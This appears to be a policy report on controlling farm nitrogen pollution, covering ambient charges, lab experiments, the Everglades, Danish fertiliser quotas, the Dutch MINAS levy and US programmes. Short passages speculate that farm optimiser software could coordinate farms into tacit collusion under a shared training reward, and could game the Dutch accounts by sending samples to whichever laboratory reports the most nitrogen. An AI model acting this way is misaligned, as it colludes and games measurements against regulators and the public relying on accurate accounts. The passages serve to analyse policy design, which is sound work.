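Governments have mostly relied on voluntary programmes for farm pollution. Segerson and Wu (2003), in *Nonpoint Pollution Control*, studied a voluntary programme with an ambient charge as a backup. The regulator announces a target and lets farmers choose how to meet it. If they miss it, the regulator pays to learn about each farm's characteristics and imposes a permanent charge. If the threat of the charge is enough to make farmers meet the target, the regulator never has to collect that information.

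The details of the threat matter a great deal. If the charge will apply only to pollution above the target, farmers do best to ignore the target in the first year and meet it afterwards, when meeting it costs them no charges. The regulator can remove this temptation by charging from a cutoff slightly below the target, so that farmers who fail will pay something every year from then on. For a single farm, the cutoff must be below the target by at least

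r × cost of meeting the target ÷ charge per kilogram

At a 5% discount rate, the invented cost of $25.92 and a charge of $5 give a gap of only 0.26 kg. With ten identical farms, a gap of that size in the total is enough to make meeting the target a stable outcome.

However, this is not the only stable outcome. If nobody expects the others to make an effort, all ten farms will stay at 180 kg until the charge is imposed. When farms have different costs, some can also do less than their share while others make up for it. Segerson and Wu show that a retroactive charge, which also covers the first year, eliminates both problems, and that a threat to cut farm subsidies would work like a threatened charge. But farmers who accepted a voluntary programme may not consider it voluntary if it is backed by a retroactive tax.

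### What people do in the laboratory

Economists have tested these schemes mostly on students, who play the role of polluting firms for money. In an early experiment, *Exogenous Targeting Instruments as a Solution to Group Moral Hazards*, Spraggon (1998) compared four of the contracts and found that some could largely overcome the incentive to free-ride for the group as a whole. A later experiment, *Exogenous Targeting Instruments with Heterogeneous Agents*, used polluters who differed from one another. Those groups also reached the target, but with substantial inefficiency and inequality.

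Suter, Vossler and colleagues (2006) tested both the charge and the threat of it in *An Experimental Exploration of Voluntary Mechanisms to Reduce Nonpoint Source Water Pollution*. At Cornell University, they put participants into groups of six and modelled each participant's earnings on those of a New York dairy farm with 200 cows. Without a policy, each participant earned the most by emitting 20 units, but the target for the group was 72 units, or 12 each. After five rounds without a policy, some groups played 18 rounds in which every participant paid 2,500 tokens for each unit of the group's total above a cutoff. The other groups could meet the target voluntarily, but if they missed it, they faced the charge for three rounds. In one version of the threat, the further a group exceeded the target, the lower the cutoff became.

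Efficiency in the table is the share of the possible gain to society that the groups achieved, assuming each unit of pollution does the same damage. Emissions under the threat are from voluntary rounds.

| Scheme and cutoff | Emissions per person, early rounds | Emissions per person, late rounds | Rounds meeting target voluntarily, of 18 | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge, 72 | 13.5 | 13.6 | – | 81.5% |
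| Charge, 50 | 9.9 | 10.6 | – | 64.3% |
| Threat, 66 | 14.8 | 17.3 | 1.5 | 79.9% |
| Threat, 50 | 12.9 | 14.2 | 5.75 | 75.4% |
| Threat, cutoff depends on the miss | 12.9 | 13.8 | 3.5 | 82.4% |
| Threat, 50, with discussion | Not reported | Not reported | 17 | 98.3% |

The plain charge worked fairly well, achieving about four-fifths of the intended cut. Suter and colleagues report similar results from two earlier experiments, in which average emissions were 19% and 27% above the optimum. With the lower cutoff, participants cut too much, although they could not talk to each other. Emitting 8 units each would have maximised the group's earnings, and they moved part of the way towards that level. This over-cutting may depend on the setting, since Suter, Vossler and colleagues (2008), in *Experiments on Damage-Based Ambient Taxes for Nonpoint Source Polluters*, found that changing the cutoff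 did not affect average emissions, though it made individual decisions less efficient.

Without discussion, the threat mostly failed. Over 80% of participants did their share in the first policy round, but the rest were enough to make most groups miss the target, and those who had done their share gradually gave up. Results also varied widely between groups. With a cutoff of 50, one group met the target in all 18 rounds and two never did. When groups could talk for up to five minutes every five rounds, they missed the target only once, because of a typing error.

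Discussion does not always help. *Communication and Incentive Mechanisms Based on Group Performance* (Vossler, Poe and colleagues, 2006) found that it made fixed fines more efficient. But Segerson's review reports that discussion can also lead groups to cut pollution too much when they stand to gain money from it, as the coordinating farms in the example do. According to the review, experiments with farmers and other resource users have given broadly similar results, though most tested collective rewards rather than charges.

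The task in the 2006 experiment was easier than the one farmers face in a real catchment. Six people could see their payoffs on a sheet of paper, every participant had the same costs, and there was no weather or delay.

### The Everglades

The closest real example is in Florida and concerns phosphorus, not nitrogen. The Everglades Agricultural Area, 300,000 hectares of mostly sugar cane, drains towards the Everglades wetlands. The state's Everglades Forever Act of 1994 requires the area's farms as a group to release 25% less phosphorus than in the baseline period of 1979 to 1988. Our Land and Water's *Incentives for Change* explains that no farm faces individual penalties as long as the group meets this target. The farms also pay a land tax that helps to fund treatment wetlands. According to Karp, the tax rises if the group misses the target, and Suter and colleagues mention a tax break if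 the group's reduction exceeds 25%.

The group has usually done far better than required. Florida Politics gives an average reduction of 57% since 1996, and the regional water agency, SFWMD (2026), reports 65% for the year to April 2026. But after two years of hurricanes and a record water shortage, the reduction in the 2007 water year was only 18%, according to WaterWorld's *Everglades ag area achieves 18% phosphorus reduction* (2007). This is an example of the weather risk that Segerson described.

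It is hard to say how much of the reduction collective liability caused. Melodie Naja of the Everglades Foundation told the radio station WLRN (2016) that farmers had already cut phosphorus by 68% in 1996, the first full year. She would have expected better practices to take several years to show results, so the target may have been easy. Some of the practices also saved farmers money, for example by reducing pumping. Weiss, summarising research by Landon Yoder and Rinku Roy Chowdhury, adds that pressure from lawsuits pushed farmers to work with each other and with regulators.

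Even so, some farms performed badly while the group complied. *Compelling collective action* (Yoder, 2019) treats this as a shortcoming of joint compliance. A regulator has little reason to pursue those farms when the group meets its target. The Everglades farms are also unusual because they pump their drainage through structures where each farm's discharge can be measured. Florida could have held each farm responsible but chose to hold the group responsible, so the programme provides little evidence about places where nobody can tell who is polluting. Success on the farms does not guarantee clean water downstream. *Pollution Persists in the Florida Everglades Despite 40-Year Restoration Effort, Report Says* (Inside Climate News) describes continuing pollution, although more than 98% of the protected areas met one state phosphorus standard in the 2025 water year.

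### Ten copies of one optimiser

The theory and the experiments concern people who decide separately or agree to cooperate. If many farms in a catchment follow the same optimiser, they will make similar choices without any agreement. The discussion below is an inference from the models above and the invented field, not an experimental result.

Similar choices alone do not undermine the charge. If each copy maximises its own farm's profit and treats the leaching from other farms as given, all ten recommend 144 kg, the amount independent farmers would choose. But if the software company maximises its customers' combined profit, it would recommend 51 kg to all ten. It could do this without the ability to observe neighbours and punish those who cheat, which Millock and Salanié say cooperation among farmers depends on.

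A company could reach that outcome without intending to. Suppose it trains the optimiser by trial and error and includes the ambient charge in the reward. If it simulates one farm and holds the others fixed, the optimiser should learn to apply 144 kg. If it runs each candidate policy on all ten farms at once, every trial changes the leaching from all ten, and the policy with the highest reward applies 51 kg. The regulator would see the same software on the same farms in both cases, and could tell the cases apart only by what the farms do or by inspecting how the company trained the optimiser.

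The right charge also depends on the optimiser's market share. If six of the ten farms use an optimiser that maximises their joint profit, a charge of $5 leads those six to apply 72 kg while the other four apply 144 kg. The right charge would be about 83 cents for the six and $5 for the four, so no single rate suits both. Charging only for the excess over the target would remove the reward for cutting too far, except where uncertain weather makes a margin of safety worth having.

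Copies of the same software also make the same mistakes. When ten farmers each misjudge their nitrogen by 20 kg, some too high and some too low, the errors mostly cancel out in the total. If a shared error leads all ten copies to recommend 164 kg instead of 144, the total exceeds the target by 61.6 kg and each farm owes $308.

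## Did limits on fertiliser and on surpluses work in Denmark and the Netherlands?

Denmark and the Netherlands regulated each farm separately, using its own records rather than measurements from a shared stream. Since 1993 Denmark has limited how much nitrogen a farm may apply. From 1998 to 2005 the Netherlands charged farms for any nitrogen surplus above an allowance. Nitrogen applied and nitrogen surplus are both proxies for leaching. Farms in both countries also keep large numbers of pigs and dairy cows, whose manure is much harder to account for than bagged fertiliser.

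The EU Nitrates Directive of 1991 binds both countries. *Opinion of Advocate General Léger* (2002), a legal opinion for the European Court of Justice, sets out its main terms. Governments must limit how much fertiliser farmers put on the land, based on a balance between what crops need and what soil, manure and fertiliser supply. No farm may apply manure containing more than 170 kg of nitrogen per hectare a year, unless the country justifies a different amount to the European Commission. The directive treats water with more than 50 mg of nitrate per litre as polluted.

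### How the Danish quota works

In 1986, dead lobsters in the Kattegat, the sea between Denmark and Sweden, prompted Danish politicians to act. The next year they set a target of halving nitrogen leaching from farms. Sommer and Knudsen (2021) describe Denmark's efforts to reduce this pollution in *Impact of Danish Livestock and Manure Management Regulations on Nitrogen Pollution*. Farm advisers had already campaigned with the slogan that manure is as good as gold, but this had little effect on pollution. The government then made farmers build bigger manure stores, tied the number of animals to the area of land, and banned most spreading of liquid manure between harvest and spring. In 1993/94 it added a nitrogen quota for every farm.

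The quota is the sum, over all the farm's crops, of the area multiplied by a norm, which is the nitrogen rate allowed for that crop on that type of soil. A board of officials, scientists and farm advisers works out the economic optimum for each crop from field trials and five-year average prices. The ministry can then set the norm at the optimum or below it. Manure counts towards the quota:

fertiliser allowed = quota − required share × nitrogen in manure − adjustments for catch crops

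Catch crops are plants such as grass or mustard that take up nitrate in autumn, before winter rain can wash it out. Sommer and Knudsen work through an example of a pig farm with 100 hectares, under the rules for 2020/21:

| Step | Nitrogen (kg) |
|---|---|
| Quota for the farm's crops | 18,840 |
| Deduction for growing too few catch crops | −3,000 |
| Nitrogen that its catch crops leave for the next crop | −500 |
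| 80% of the 14,092 kg in the pigs' manure | −11,274 |
| Mineral fertiliser the farm may use | 4,066 |

The 80% is an assumption about how much mineral fertiliser the manure can replace, and nobody measures whether the farm achieves it. But if the farmer spread manure carelessly and it replaced only half its nitrogen content in fertiliser, the crops would be short of about 42 kg of nitrogen per hectare, and the farmer could not legally buy fertiliser to make up the difference. The farmer therefore has a strong reason to spread manure well. The government has raised the required share several times, and Sommer and Knudsen consider the latest increase difficult to meet in practice.

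Every farmer files a fertiliser account each year, now electronically. Dealers report how much fertiliser they sell to each farm, and the ministry can check the manure figures against records from dairies and slaughterhouses. Farmers who exceed the quota pay a fine and may lose some of their EU subsidy.

### Norms below the optimum

At first the norms equalled the economic optimum, so the quota only stopped farmers from applying more than was profitable. From 1998 the government set them 10% lower, and by 2015 they were 21% below the optimum (Kronvang, Blicher-Mathiesen and Windolf, 2017, *30 years of nutrient management learnings from Denmark*). Much of this widening was unplanned. The government had fixed the national quota at 10% below the 1998 optimum. Yields and protein prices then rose, which raised the optimum, and farmers brought set-aside land back into use, which spread the same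 quota over more crops.

On the invented field, a norm 10% below the optimum allows 162 kg of nitrogen. It costs the farmer $6.48 per hectare and prevents 6.2 kg of leaching, which is about $1.05 per kilogram prevented. A norm 21% below the optimum allows 142 kg, almost exactly the best rate for society. It costs $28.58 per hectare and prevents 12.2 kg, so the average cost rises to $2.35 per kilogram.

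### What reduced the leaching?

Denmark's nitrogen surplus fell from 170 kg per hectare in 1985 to 141 in 1998, according to *Groundwater nitrate response to sustainable nitrogen management* (Hansen, Thorling and colleagues, 2017). The paper's figures for 2012 imply a surplus of around 90 to 100 kg. The nitrogen in Danish farm products stayed nearly constant after 1990, so production did not shrink. Kronvang and colleagues report that nitrate leaching from the root zone fell by 48%, from 311,000 tonnes of nitrogen in 1985 to 162,000 in 2003. These totals are modelled, but measurements in water also show a decline. The nitrogen reaching the coast from farms and other scattered sources fell by 44% between 1990 and 2015. In the shallow groundwater that Hansen and colleagues studied, average nitrate fell from about 61 to 45 mg per litre, although about 40% of the monitoring points were still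 above 50.

Roughly 30 kg of the fall in surplus came before 1998, so the norms below the optimum cannot explain it. It must be due to the manure rules, the quotas at the optimum, and whatever farmers would have done anyway. After 1998 the causes are harder to separate, because the government lowered the norms, raised the required use of manure and made catch crops compulsory in the same action plan. The further fall in leaching to 2003 is the joint effect of these measures.

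Modelled leaching then stayed at 163,000 to 165,000 tonnes from 2007 to 2011, even though the gap between the norms and the optimum kept growing. The gap grew mainly because the optimum rose, which does not remove any nitrogen from the fields. The national surplus fell by 32,000 tonnes over the same years, mostly because harvests improved, so a regulator who watched only the surplus would have expected less leaching than the model found.

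Sommer and Knudsen rank the bans on discharging manure into streams and on spreading it in autumn as the most important measures. Their ranking is plausible, since the share of liquid manure that farmers spread in spring rose from 55% in 1990 to 92% in 2018, and nitrogen spread in spring has a crop to take it up. But the ranking does not show that the low norms did little. Knudsen works for SEGES, the farmer-owned advisory service, which argued for years that those norms cost too much, and the evidence for the discharge ban is an unpublished observation from one region.

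### What the norms cost

Estimates of the cost to farmers varied widely while the norms were in force. Sommer and Knudsen list figures from €28 to €180 per hectare a year, including Knudsen's own estimate of €120. SEGES estimated the yield loss in wheat at 0.6 to 0.73 tonnes per hectare, while two universities estimated the loss in cereals at 0.3 and 0.5 tonnes.

When the government raised the norms again, wheat and barley yields rose by 0.2 to 0.3 tonnes per hectare, about 4%, slightly more than field trials had suggested. On that basis, the low norms had cost Danish farming DKK 460 to 900 million a year. Over about 2.6 million hectares, this is about €24 to €46 per hectare, close to the lowest of the earlier estimates. These figures cover only the years up to 2019, so they may miss some of the benefit of soil slowly becoming richer in nitrogen.

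Protein was a large part of the dispute, because Danish farmers feed much of their grain to pigs and have to replace missing protein with soya. The protein content of wheat fell by about two percentage points between the mid-1990s and the 2010s, a loss that Sommer and Knudsen value at nearly €70 per hectare. When the norms rose, protein content recovered by only 0.8 to 1.0 points. So the norms may explain about half of the decline, and other changes, such as higher-yielding varieties, may explain the rest.

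### The reversal of 2016

Eory and Hutchings (2017), in *A case study of agricultural nitrogen management policy in Denmark*, explain how the low norms ended. The early rules had suited farmers, who were wasting manure and could save money by using it better. Once they had made those savings, each further cut reduced profits. Farmers who opposed the rules formed a breakaway association whose members controlled about half of Denmark's farmland. Milk prices collapsed, Russia banned food imports from the EU, and a minority Liberal government with rural roots supported the farmers. In 2016 parliament let farmers fertilise up to the economic optimum again and dropped the compulsory 10-metre buffer strips along streams. The minister responsible had to resign because she had presented Aarhus University's assessment of the environmental effects in a way the university could not support.

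The government planned to offset the extra nitrogen with voluntary wetlands and catch crops. The European Commission doubted this would be enough and threatened court action, so Denmark made catch crops compulsory in the most sensitive catchments and paid farmers for them. Because norms and catch crops increased together, later changes in leaching cannot show what the norms alone had achieved.

The new rules also vary by place. In Denmark, on average only about 30% of the nitrogen that leaves the root zone reaches the coast, because microbes turn the rest into gas on the way. The share depends on the local geology, so officials use a map of these natural losses to set a catch-crop requirement for each coastal catchment. Kronvang and colleagues describe the first version of the map as coarse, with a single figure for each of 91 river basins, and hope for one that is accurate for individual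 fields.

By autumn 2020, catch crops or approved alternatives covered a quarter of Danish farmland. One alternative is a lower nitrogen quota, so some farmers now choose to fertilise below the optimum rather than give up a profitable winter crop. According to Sommer and Knudsen, the change brought farmers little financial benefit and made the rules far more complicated. The Danish manure regulations have grown from 25 pages to 250, partly because farmers keep asking for flexibility and every option needs its own rule.

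### How the Dutch levy worked

The Dutch system was called MINAS, short for mineral accounting system. It treated the farm as a box and counted only the nitrogen and phosphorus that crossed the farm gate:

surplus = nitrogen in feed, fertiliser, animals and manure bought − nitrogen in milk, animals, crops and manure sold

levy = rate × (surplus − levy-free surplus)

A farm with a surplus below the levy-free level paid nothing. Wright and Mallia (2008), in *The Dutch Approach to the Implementation of the Nitrate Directive*, list the levy-free surpluses, in kilograms of nitrogen per hectare:

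| Land | 1998 | 2000 | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grassland, dry sand | 300 | 275 | 140 |
| Grassland, other soils | 300 | 275 | 180 |
| Arable, dry sand | 175 | 150 | 60 |
| Arable, clay and other soils | 175 | 150 | 100 |

The levy started at €0.68 per kilogram of nitrogen. In 2002 the government raised it to between €2.53 and €5.07, five to ten times the price of nitrogen fertiliser. A grassland farm on clay with a surplus of 250 kg per hectare would have paid nothing in 1998 and at least €177 per hectare in 2003. MINAS began with the farms that had the most animals per hectare and covered all farms from 2001, with exemptions for hobby farms and garden centres (European Commission, 2001).

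Economists liked the design of MINAS because farmers could choose the cheapest way to reduce their surplus. They could buy less fertiliser, feed less protein, grow more grass or send manure away. A tax on fertiliser alone would have encouraged them to use more manure instead, but MINAS counted both.

But the free allowance weakened the incentive. If the grain on the invented field contains 1.2% nitrogen, the surplus at the economic optimum is about 49 kg per hectare, which is below even the strictest Dutch allowance. The farm would have paid nothing and had no reason to reduce its 42 kg of leaching. Without the allowance, a levy of about $1.73 per kilogram of surplus would have brought the fertiliser rate down to 144 kg.

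### What the levy achieved

On Dutch dairy farms, the surplus fell by about 50 kg per hectare at little or no cost to the farmer, according to *Economic and environmental effects of the manure policy in the Netherlands* (Westhoek, van den Berg and colleagues, 2004). *Mineral surplus in agriculture drops sharply* (Olsthoorn and Fong, 2005) reports that the national surplus, after hardly changing for years, was 34% lower in 2002 than in 1997. It did not fall further in 2003. Denmark took more than a decade to achieve a similar percentage cut, though Dutch farms started with more waste to remove.

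The levy was only one cause of the fall in nitrogen concentrations. The government also limited the number of animals and cut the pig quota by 10%. MNP-RIVM's *Mineralen beter geregeld* (2004), the official evaluation, credits the ceilings on animal numbers with stopping large farms from expanding, but still names MINAS as the main cause of the fall.

Estimates of how far groundwater nitrate fell differ. MNP-RIVM found a substantial drop, while Westhoek and colleagues, writing in the same year, found only a small one. A later official evaluation from 2012, quoted in Lowie's *Mestbeleid* (2014), found that groundwater improved between 1990 and 2003 largely in line with the falling surplus. It attributed most of the improvement in rivers and lakes to other measures, such as sewage treatment. This supports the view that MINAS helped groundwater, but the size of its effect remains uncertain.

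MINAS did not achieve its environmental goal. Farms largely met the official allowances, but the allowances were too generous, some standard figures for crop removal and gas losses were unrealistic, and the accounts left out some inputs. *Environmental effects of manure policy options in The Netherlands* (2004) estimates that on dry sandy soils the surplus has to be below 60 to 140 kg per hectare, depending on land use, to keep groundwater nitrate under 50 mg per litre. The allowances for such soils did not fall to that range until 2003.

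### Why MINAS ended

The European Commission sued the Netherlands in 2000. In *Commission of the European Communities v Kingdom of the Netherlands* (2003), case C-322/00, the European Court of Justice ruled that the Nitrates Directive requires limits on how much nitrogen farmers apply, and that limits on how much they lose are no substitute. The judges reasoned that a limit on losses restricts manure only indirectly and comes too late, because a farm that exceeds it has already contributed to pollution, and making the farmer pay does not undo that.

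The European Court of Justice judged the Dutch rules as they stood on 6 December 1999, before the government tightened the allowances and raised the levy. It did not find that MINAS had failed in practice. The Commission had also argued that the levy was too low, citing a survey in which at least 10% of farmers preferred to pay it because getting rid of manure cost nearly as much. The court did not decide that point because it had already found that MINAS was the wrong type of rule. An economist would not see a farmer's choice to pay as a failure if the levy covered the damage, but the directive sets a ceiling for every farm, so paying to exceed it is a breach.

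Léger, who had advised the court to rule this way, added that farmers find an application limit simpler to follow, and that exceeding one does not always cause pollution, for instance in a dry year. But a farm can also stay within the limit and still leach a good deal of nitrate in a wet winter.

Wright and Mallia report that the Netherlands was also fined €250 million. That is probably a mistake, because the Commission had asked only for a declaration that the Netherlands was in breach and for its legal costs.

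They also argue that MINAS would have collapsed even without the judgment, and the administrative record partly supports this. The office that ran the system grew from about 100 staff in 1996 to 678 in 2001. In 2002 it spent €52 million, four times the original forecast, and received 11,000 objections and appeals about MINAS. The Algemene Rekenkamer (2001), the national audit office, found that checks on farmers' returns were not yet working properly and that the government had too few staff to process the 1998 returns. An assessment sent to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, described enforcement in 2000 and 2001 as still being set up.

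Errors in the accounts did the most damage on pig farms. A typical Dutch farm with 1,000 places for fattening pigs had only 5.2 hectares of land, so nearly all its manure had to leave by truck, and each load had to be weighed and sampled. If such a farm sent away manure containing 8,000 kg of nitrogen and the tests came out 5% too low, its account would show a false surplus of 400 kg. That is 77 kg per hectare, which would use up most or all of the arable allowance for 2003. A dairy farm with plenty of land could easily absorb the same error.

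The measured errors were often larger than 5%, especially for phosphorus, on which MINAS also charged a levy. Samples taken while a truck was loading had a random error of 16%. When researchers sent the same pig manure to nine approved laboratories, the results differed by up to 26%. Random errors average out over many loads, but phosphorus also settled at the bottom of manure pits and stayed behind when the farmer emptied them, which biased the account in one direction. Wright and Mallia report unjustified levies of up to €70,000 and estimate that about half of pig producers suffered to some degree. A pig farmers' union commissioned the studies of these errors from researchers at Wageningen University, and farmers then used the studies in court.

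Some farmers also cheated. Wright and Mallia describe widespread fraud and refusals to pay, but do not give an amount. According to Parlementaire Monitor, the government responded by requiring transporters to use automatic sample packers from January 2001, so that nobody could handle the sample, and it planned to link each load electronically to its sample and transport document.

These problems left MINAS with few defenders, but it ended when it did because of the court case. In a letter to parliament, the minister gave the judgment as the reason for a new policy (Ministerie van LNV, *Evaluatie Meststoffenwet*, 2004). MNP-RIVM called the system costly for the government but successful in lowering nitrogen concentrations. Wright and Mallia claim that MINAS would have ended anyway, but they rely largely on seven interviews from late 2003, around the time of the judgment, when it was easy to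 say the system was finished. The government could also have exempted farms with almost no land from the levy and regulated their manure in another way.

In 2006 the Netherlands switched to application limits, one for nitrogen in manure and another for total nitrogen, which varies by crop and soil. The European Commission noted in its comments on the plan that the limits would be based on a balance between crop needs and all sources of nitrogen, as the directive requires. The switch did not bring a second large fall in nutrient concentrations. The 2012 evaluation found that the decline did not clearly continue after 2003, though the new limits are not solely to blame, since the easiest reductions had already been made.

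### Where the two countries stand now

Dutch farms with mostly grassland were exempt from the manure limit for many years, on the grounds that grass has a long growing season and takes up a lot of nitrogen. In 2022 the European Commission decided to phase out the exemption, which expired at the end of 2025. That returned these farms to the general limit of 170 kg of manure nitrogen per hectare, alongside the limits on total nitrogen. MNP-RIVM had warned in 2004 that application limits would force dairy farmers to send more manure off their farms and leave less room for manure from pig farms. The Netherlands therefore still needs to know what each truckload of manure contains, even without a levy on the surplus.

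Denmark is now trying to reduce nitrogen by farming less land. In November 2024, a parliamentary majority adopted the Green Tripartite, an agreement between the government, farmers, industry and conservationists. Under the agreement, Denmark plans to plant 250,000 hectares of forest and take 140,000 hectares of carbon-rich lowland out of cultivation. One aim is to cut the nitrogen reaching the coast by about 13,800 tonnes a year. The agreement also includes a tax on livestock greenhouse gases from 2030. Danish politicians had discussed taxes on fertiliser and on nitrogen surpluses for decades without adopting either, so the livestock tax is a new step towards charging farms for an estimated outcome.

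### Limits, levies and optimisers

The Danish quota was easier to enforce than a levy on surpluses, mainly because officials needed only dealers' invoices for fertiliser and standard figures for manure. A surplus is the difference between two large totals, so a relatively small error in either can exceed the surplus itself. But a fixed limit does not adjust when circumstances change. As yields and prices rose, the Danish limit cost farmers steadily more until they had it removed. A levy caps the cost, because a farmer can always pay it instead of cutting further.

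Neither proxy accounts for differences in leaching between fields. Suppose a farm has two hectares with the yield curve of the invented field, but leaching rises twice as fast with nitrogen on one of them because it is sandy. The best rates for society are 144 kg on the ordinary hectare and 120 kg on the sandy one. A farm optimiser with a quota of 264 kg for both would apply 132 kg to each, because that is most profitable. A surplus levy would not change this even split, since equal rates and equal yields leave equal surpluses. The Dutch dealt with this by giving dry sand a smaller allowance, and the Danes by setting requirements for each catchment.

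An optimiser would also exploit weaknesses in the accounts. Under a quota, it would benefit if less of the nitrogen in manure counted towards the limit, but the government fixes that share. Under MINAS, it could have reduced the levy by sending manure samples to whichever laboratory reported the most nitrogen. Laboratories' results differed by up to 26%, so this would often have been cheaper than changing how the farm was run.

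## What have voluntary practices and catchment targets achieved in the United States?

Denmark and the Netherlands regulated nitrogen farm by farm, but American federal law leaves most decisions about it to farmers. The Clean Water Act of 1972 forbids anyone to discharge pollution into a river from a point source, such as a factory pipe or a sewage works, without a permit. The permit sets limits, and its holder must measure and report the discharge. Fields need no permit, because the Act exempts farm stormwater and the water that drains back from irrigated land. Large livestock operations can need one, but manure that rain washes off a field is generally exempt if the farmer spread it according to a nutrient plan.

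To control pollution from fields, the Act relies on planning and grants. States identify polluted waters and write programmes to reduce the pollution, federal money helps pay for better practices, and farmers decide whether to take part. States can go further, as Florida did in the Everglades and as California does by requiring farms to report their nitrogen use.

Much Midwestern farmland drains through tiles, which are buried pipes that empty into streams. *Nitrate levels in Iowa water remained high through fall, data show* (Koons, 2025) reports that several monitored tile lines carry 10 to 30 mg of nitrate per litre for most of the year. The American limit for drinking water is 10 mg per litre, counting only the nitrogen in the nitrate, which is slightly stricter than Europe's limit of 50 mg for the whole molecule. Iowa still legally classes tile drainage as a nonpoint source, even though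 it flows out of pipes.

### Dividing a limit that only some polluters must obey

When permits alone do not make a river clean enough, the Act calls for a total maximum daily load. This is the most pollution the water can receive and still meet its quality standard, and regulators divide it up:

total maximum daily load = wasteload allocations + load allocations + margin of safety

Wasteload allocations go to sources with permits. Load allocations go to everything else, including farms and natural sources.

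Suppose a river can take 1,000 kg of nitrogen a day but receives 300 kg from sewage works and 1,200 kg from farms. The regulator keeps 100 kg as a margin and allocates 200 kg to the sewage works and 700 kg to the farms. It can enforce the 200 kg through permits, but the farms have no permits. If the sewage works comply and the farms change nothing, the river still receives 1,400 kg a day, and even closing the sewage works would leave it 200 kg over the limit.

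The split is more lopsided in Iowa. Iowa State University (2025), which tracks the state's progress, estimates that point sources supplied 13,170 of the 292,022 US tons of nitrogen that left Iowa each year in 1980–1996, or 4.5%. (A US ton is 907 kg.) Permits can also be slow to reduce nitrogen. The state wants about 160 treatment plants and factories to cut theirs by 66%. Each one monitors its discharge for two years, studies its options, makes the changes, and takes samples for another year before the state uses those samples to set an enforceable limit. The number of plants that meet the nitrogen target rose from 9 in 2013 to 54 in 2023, but their combined discharge fell by only 4%.

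### The Mississippi and the Gulf

The Mississippi basin's nutrient goals are voluntary. The Hypoxia Task Force (2026), a partnership of federal agencies, 12 states and tribal representatives, wants to shrink the low-oxygen zone in the Gulf of Mexico to a five-year average below 5,000 km². The deadline was originally 2015 and is now 2035. To do this, it aims to cut the nitrogen and phosphorus that reach the Gulf by 20% by 2025 and 45% by 2035, compared with 1980–1996.

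The areas below, in square kilometres, come from a Hypoxia Task Force meeting (2026) and, for 2026, from the US ocean agency's forecast (NOAA, 2026) and survey (NOAA, 2026).

| Year | Forecast | Measured | Five-year average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 15,092 | 17,366 | 11,132 |
| 2025 | 14,437 | 11,401 | 12,315 |
| 2026 | 18,200 | 3,450 | 9,700 |

The 2026 zone was the second smallest in 40 years of measurement, mainly because Tropical Storm Bertha stirred oxygen into the water just before the survey ship left. Changes in farming contributed little. If the zone had matched the forecast, the five-year average would have risen to about 12,650 km² instead of falling.

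The nitrogen load is a better guide. Government scientists adjust for wet and dry years by estimating what the rivers would have carried at average flow. By this measure, nitrogen in 2025 was 28% below the baseline, well past the interim target, according to EPA's *Tracking Outcomes and Metrics to Measure Progress*. Phosphorus was 13% above the baseline.

### Iowa's nitrate

Iowa covers 4.5% of the land that drains to the Gulf through the Mississippi and Atchafalaya rivers but supplies 29% of the nitrate, according to IIHR (2021), a water research institute at the University of Iowa. Its Nutrient Reduction Strategy of 2013 adopted the 45% goal and asks fields for a 41% cut in nitrogen, through practices that farmers adopt voluntarily. Iowa State University reports these five-year averages from river monitoring:

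| Five years to | River flow (inches a year) | Nitrate load (US tons a year) | Load per inch of flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 6.59 | 185,040 | 27,302 |
| 2014 | 11.31 | 285,744 | 25,107 |
| 2019 | 15.15 | 418,077 | 28,289 |
| 2024 | 6.85 | 170,068 | 23,156 |

The nitrate load rises and falls mostly with river flow. The first and last periods were about equally dry, and the load was 8% lower in the last, or 15% lower per inch of flow. Farm groups cite this decline as evidence that the strategy works, but a comparison ending in 2019 would have shown a small rise. Drought probably explains part of the later fall, because nitrate stays in the soil when there is too little rain to wash it out. Iowa's rivers carried 66,080 tons in 2023, the least since records began in 2000. The next year they carried 320,001 tons, and the load per inch of flow was the highest on record.

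In *Iowa's Water Quality Transparency Problem*, Fowle (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion from the farm groups. She works for the Iowa Environmental Council, an advocacy group, and compares the ten years to 2024 with the 1980–1996 baseline and finds a 4.2% increase in nitrogen. Researchers reconstructed that baseline later from land use, rainfall, farm management and sewage data rather than measuring it, so a difference of 4% means little. Neither comparison shows a cut close to 41%.

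Iowa State University also models how each change in farming since the baseline period affects the nitrogen load:

| Change in farming | Effect on Iowa's nitrogen load in 2022 |
|---|---|
| Higher nitrogen rates on maize grown in rotation with soybeans | +13.3% |
| Cover crops | −5.3% |
| Chemicals that slow the formation of nitrate | −2.5% |
| Fertilising in spring or during the season | −1.5% |
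| Changed nitrogen rates on maize grown every year | −0.5% |
| Wetlands that remove nitrate | −0.3% |
| Bioreactors, saturated buffers and oxbows at field edges | −0.02% |

The effects overlap, so they can't be added exactly, but the reductions total about 10%, less than the increase from higher fertiliser rates alone. Counting only cover crops and wetlands would leave out that increase, even though the fertiliser rate is what a farm optimiser controls most directly.

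### Central Iowa in 2025

The Des Moines and Raccoon rivers supply drinking water to 600,000 people, according to Iowa PBS's *Study*. In 2025 a wet spring followed several dry years, and nitrate in Iowa's rivers came close to record levels. Koons reports that Central Iowa Water Works banned lawn watering for the first time, to keep demand within what it could treat. The ban lasted nearly two months, according to The Gazette. The nitrate removal system in Des Moines ran for 122 days. An earlier article in The Gazette put its running cost at up to $10,000 a day, so 122 days would cost as much as $1.2 million.

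A study for Polk County, which includes Des Moines, linked about 80% of the nitrate in the rivers to farming (Axios, *80% of Des Moines river nitrates linked to farming*, 2025). Iowa Public Radio (2025) reports that 20% came from manure, 20% from nitrogen-fixing crops such as soybeans, 18% from the air, and 2% from developed land and sewage. That leaves about 40% for fertiliser, so even perfect fertiliser advice would not solve the whole problem.

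The episode is weak evidence against the voluntary strategy, because the weather set it off and summer levels in 2013 were similar. But it is good evidence that the cost falls on the water company and its customers, even though the nitrogen came mostly from farms upstream.

### Chesapeake Bay

The Chesapeake has a total maximum daily load, which the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set in 2010 for six states and Washington, D.C. They were supposed to have all the necessary practices in place by 2025. The Chesapeake Bay Program, which coordinates the work, gives these modelled results:

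| Pollutant | 2009 | 2025 | Goal | Share of the reduction achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen (million pounds a year) | 297.1 | 252.7 | 219.5 | 57% |
| Phosphorus (million pounds a year) | 16.8 | 13.2 | 12.8 | 90% |
| Sediment (billion pounds a year) | 18.8 | 17.6 | 18.6 | 100% |

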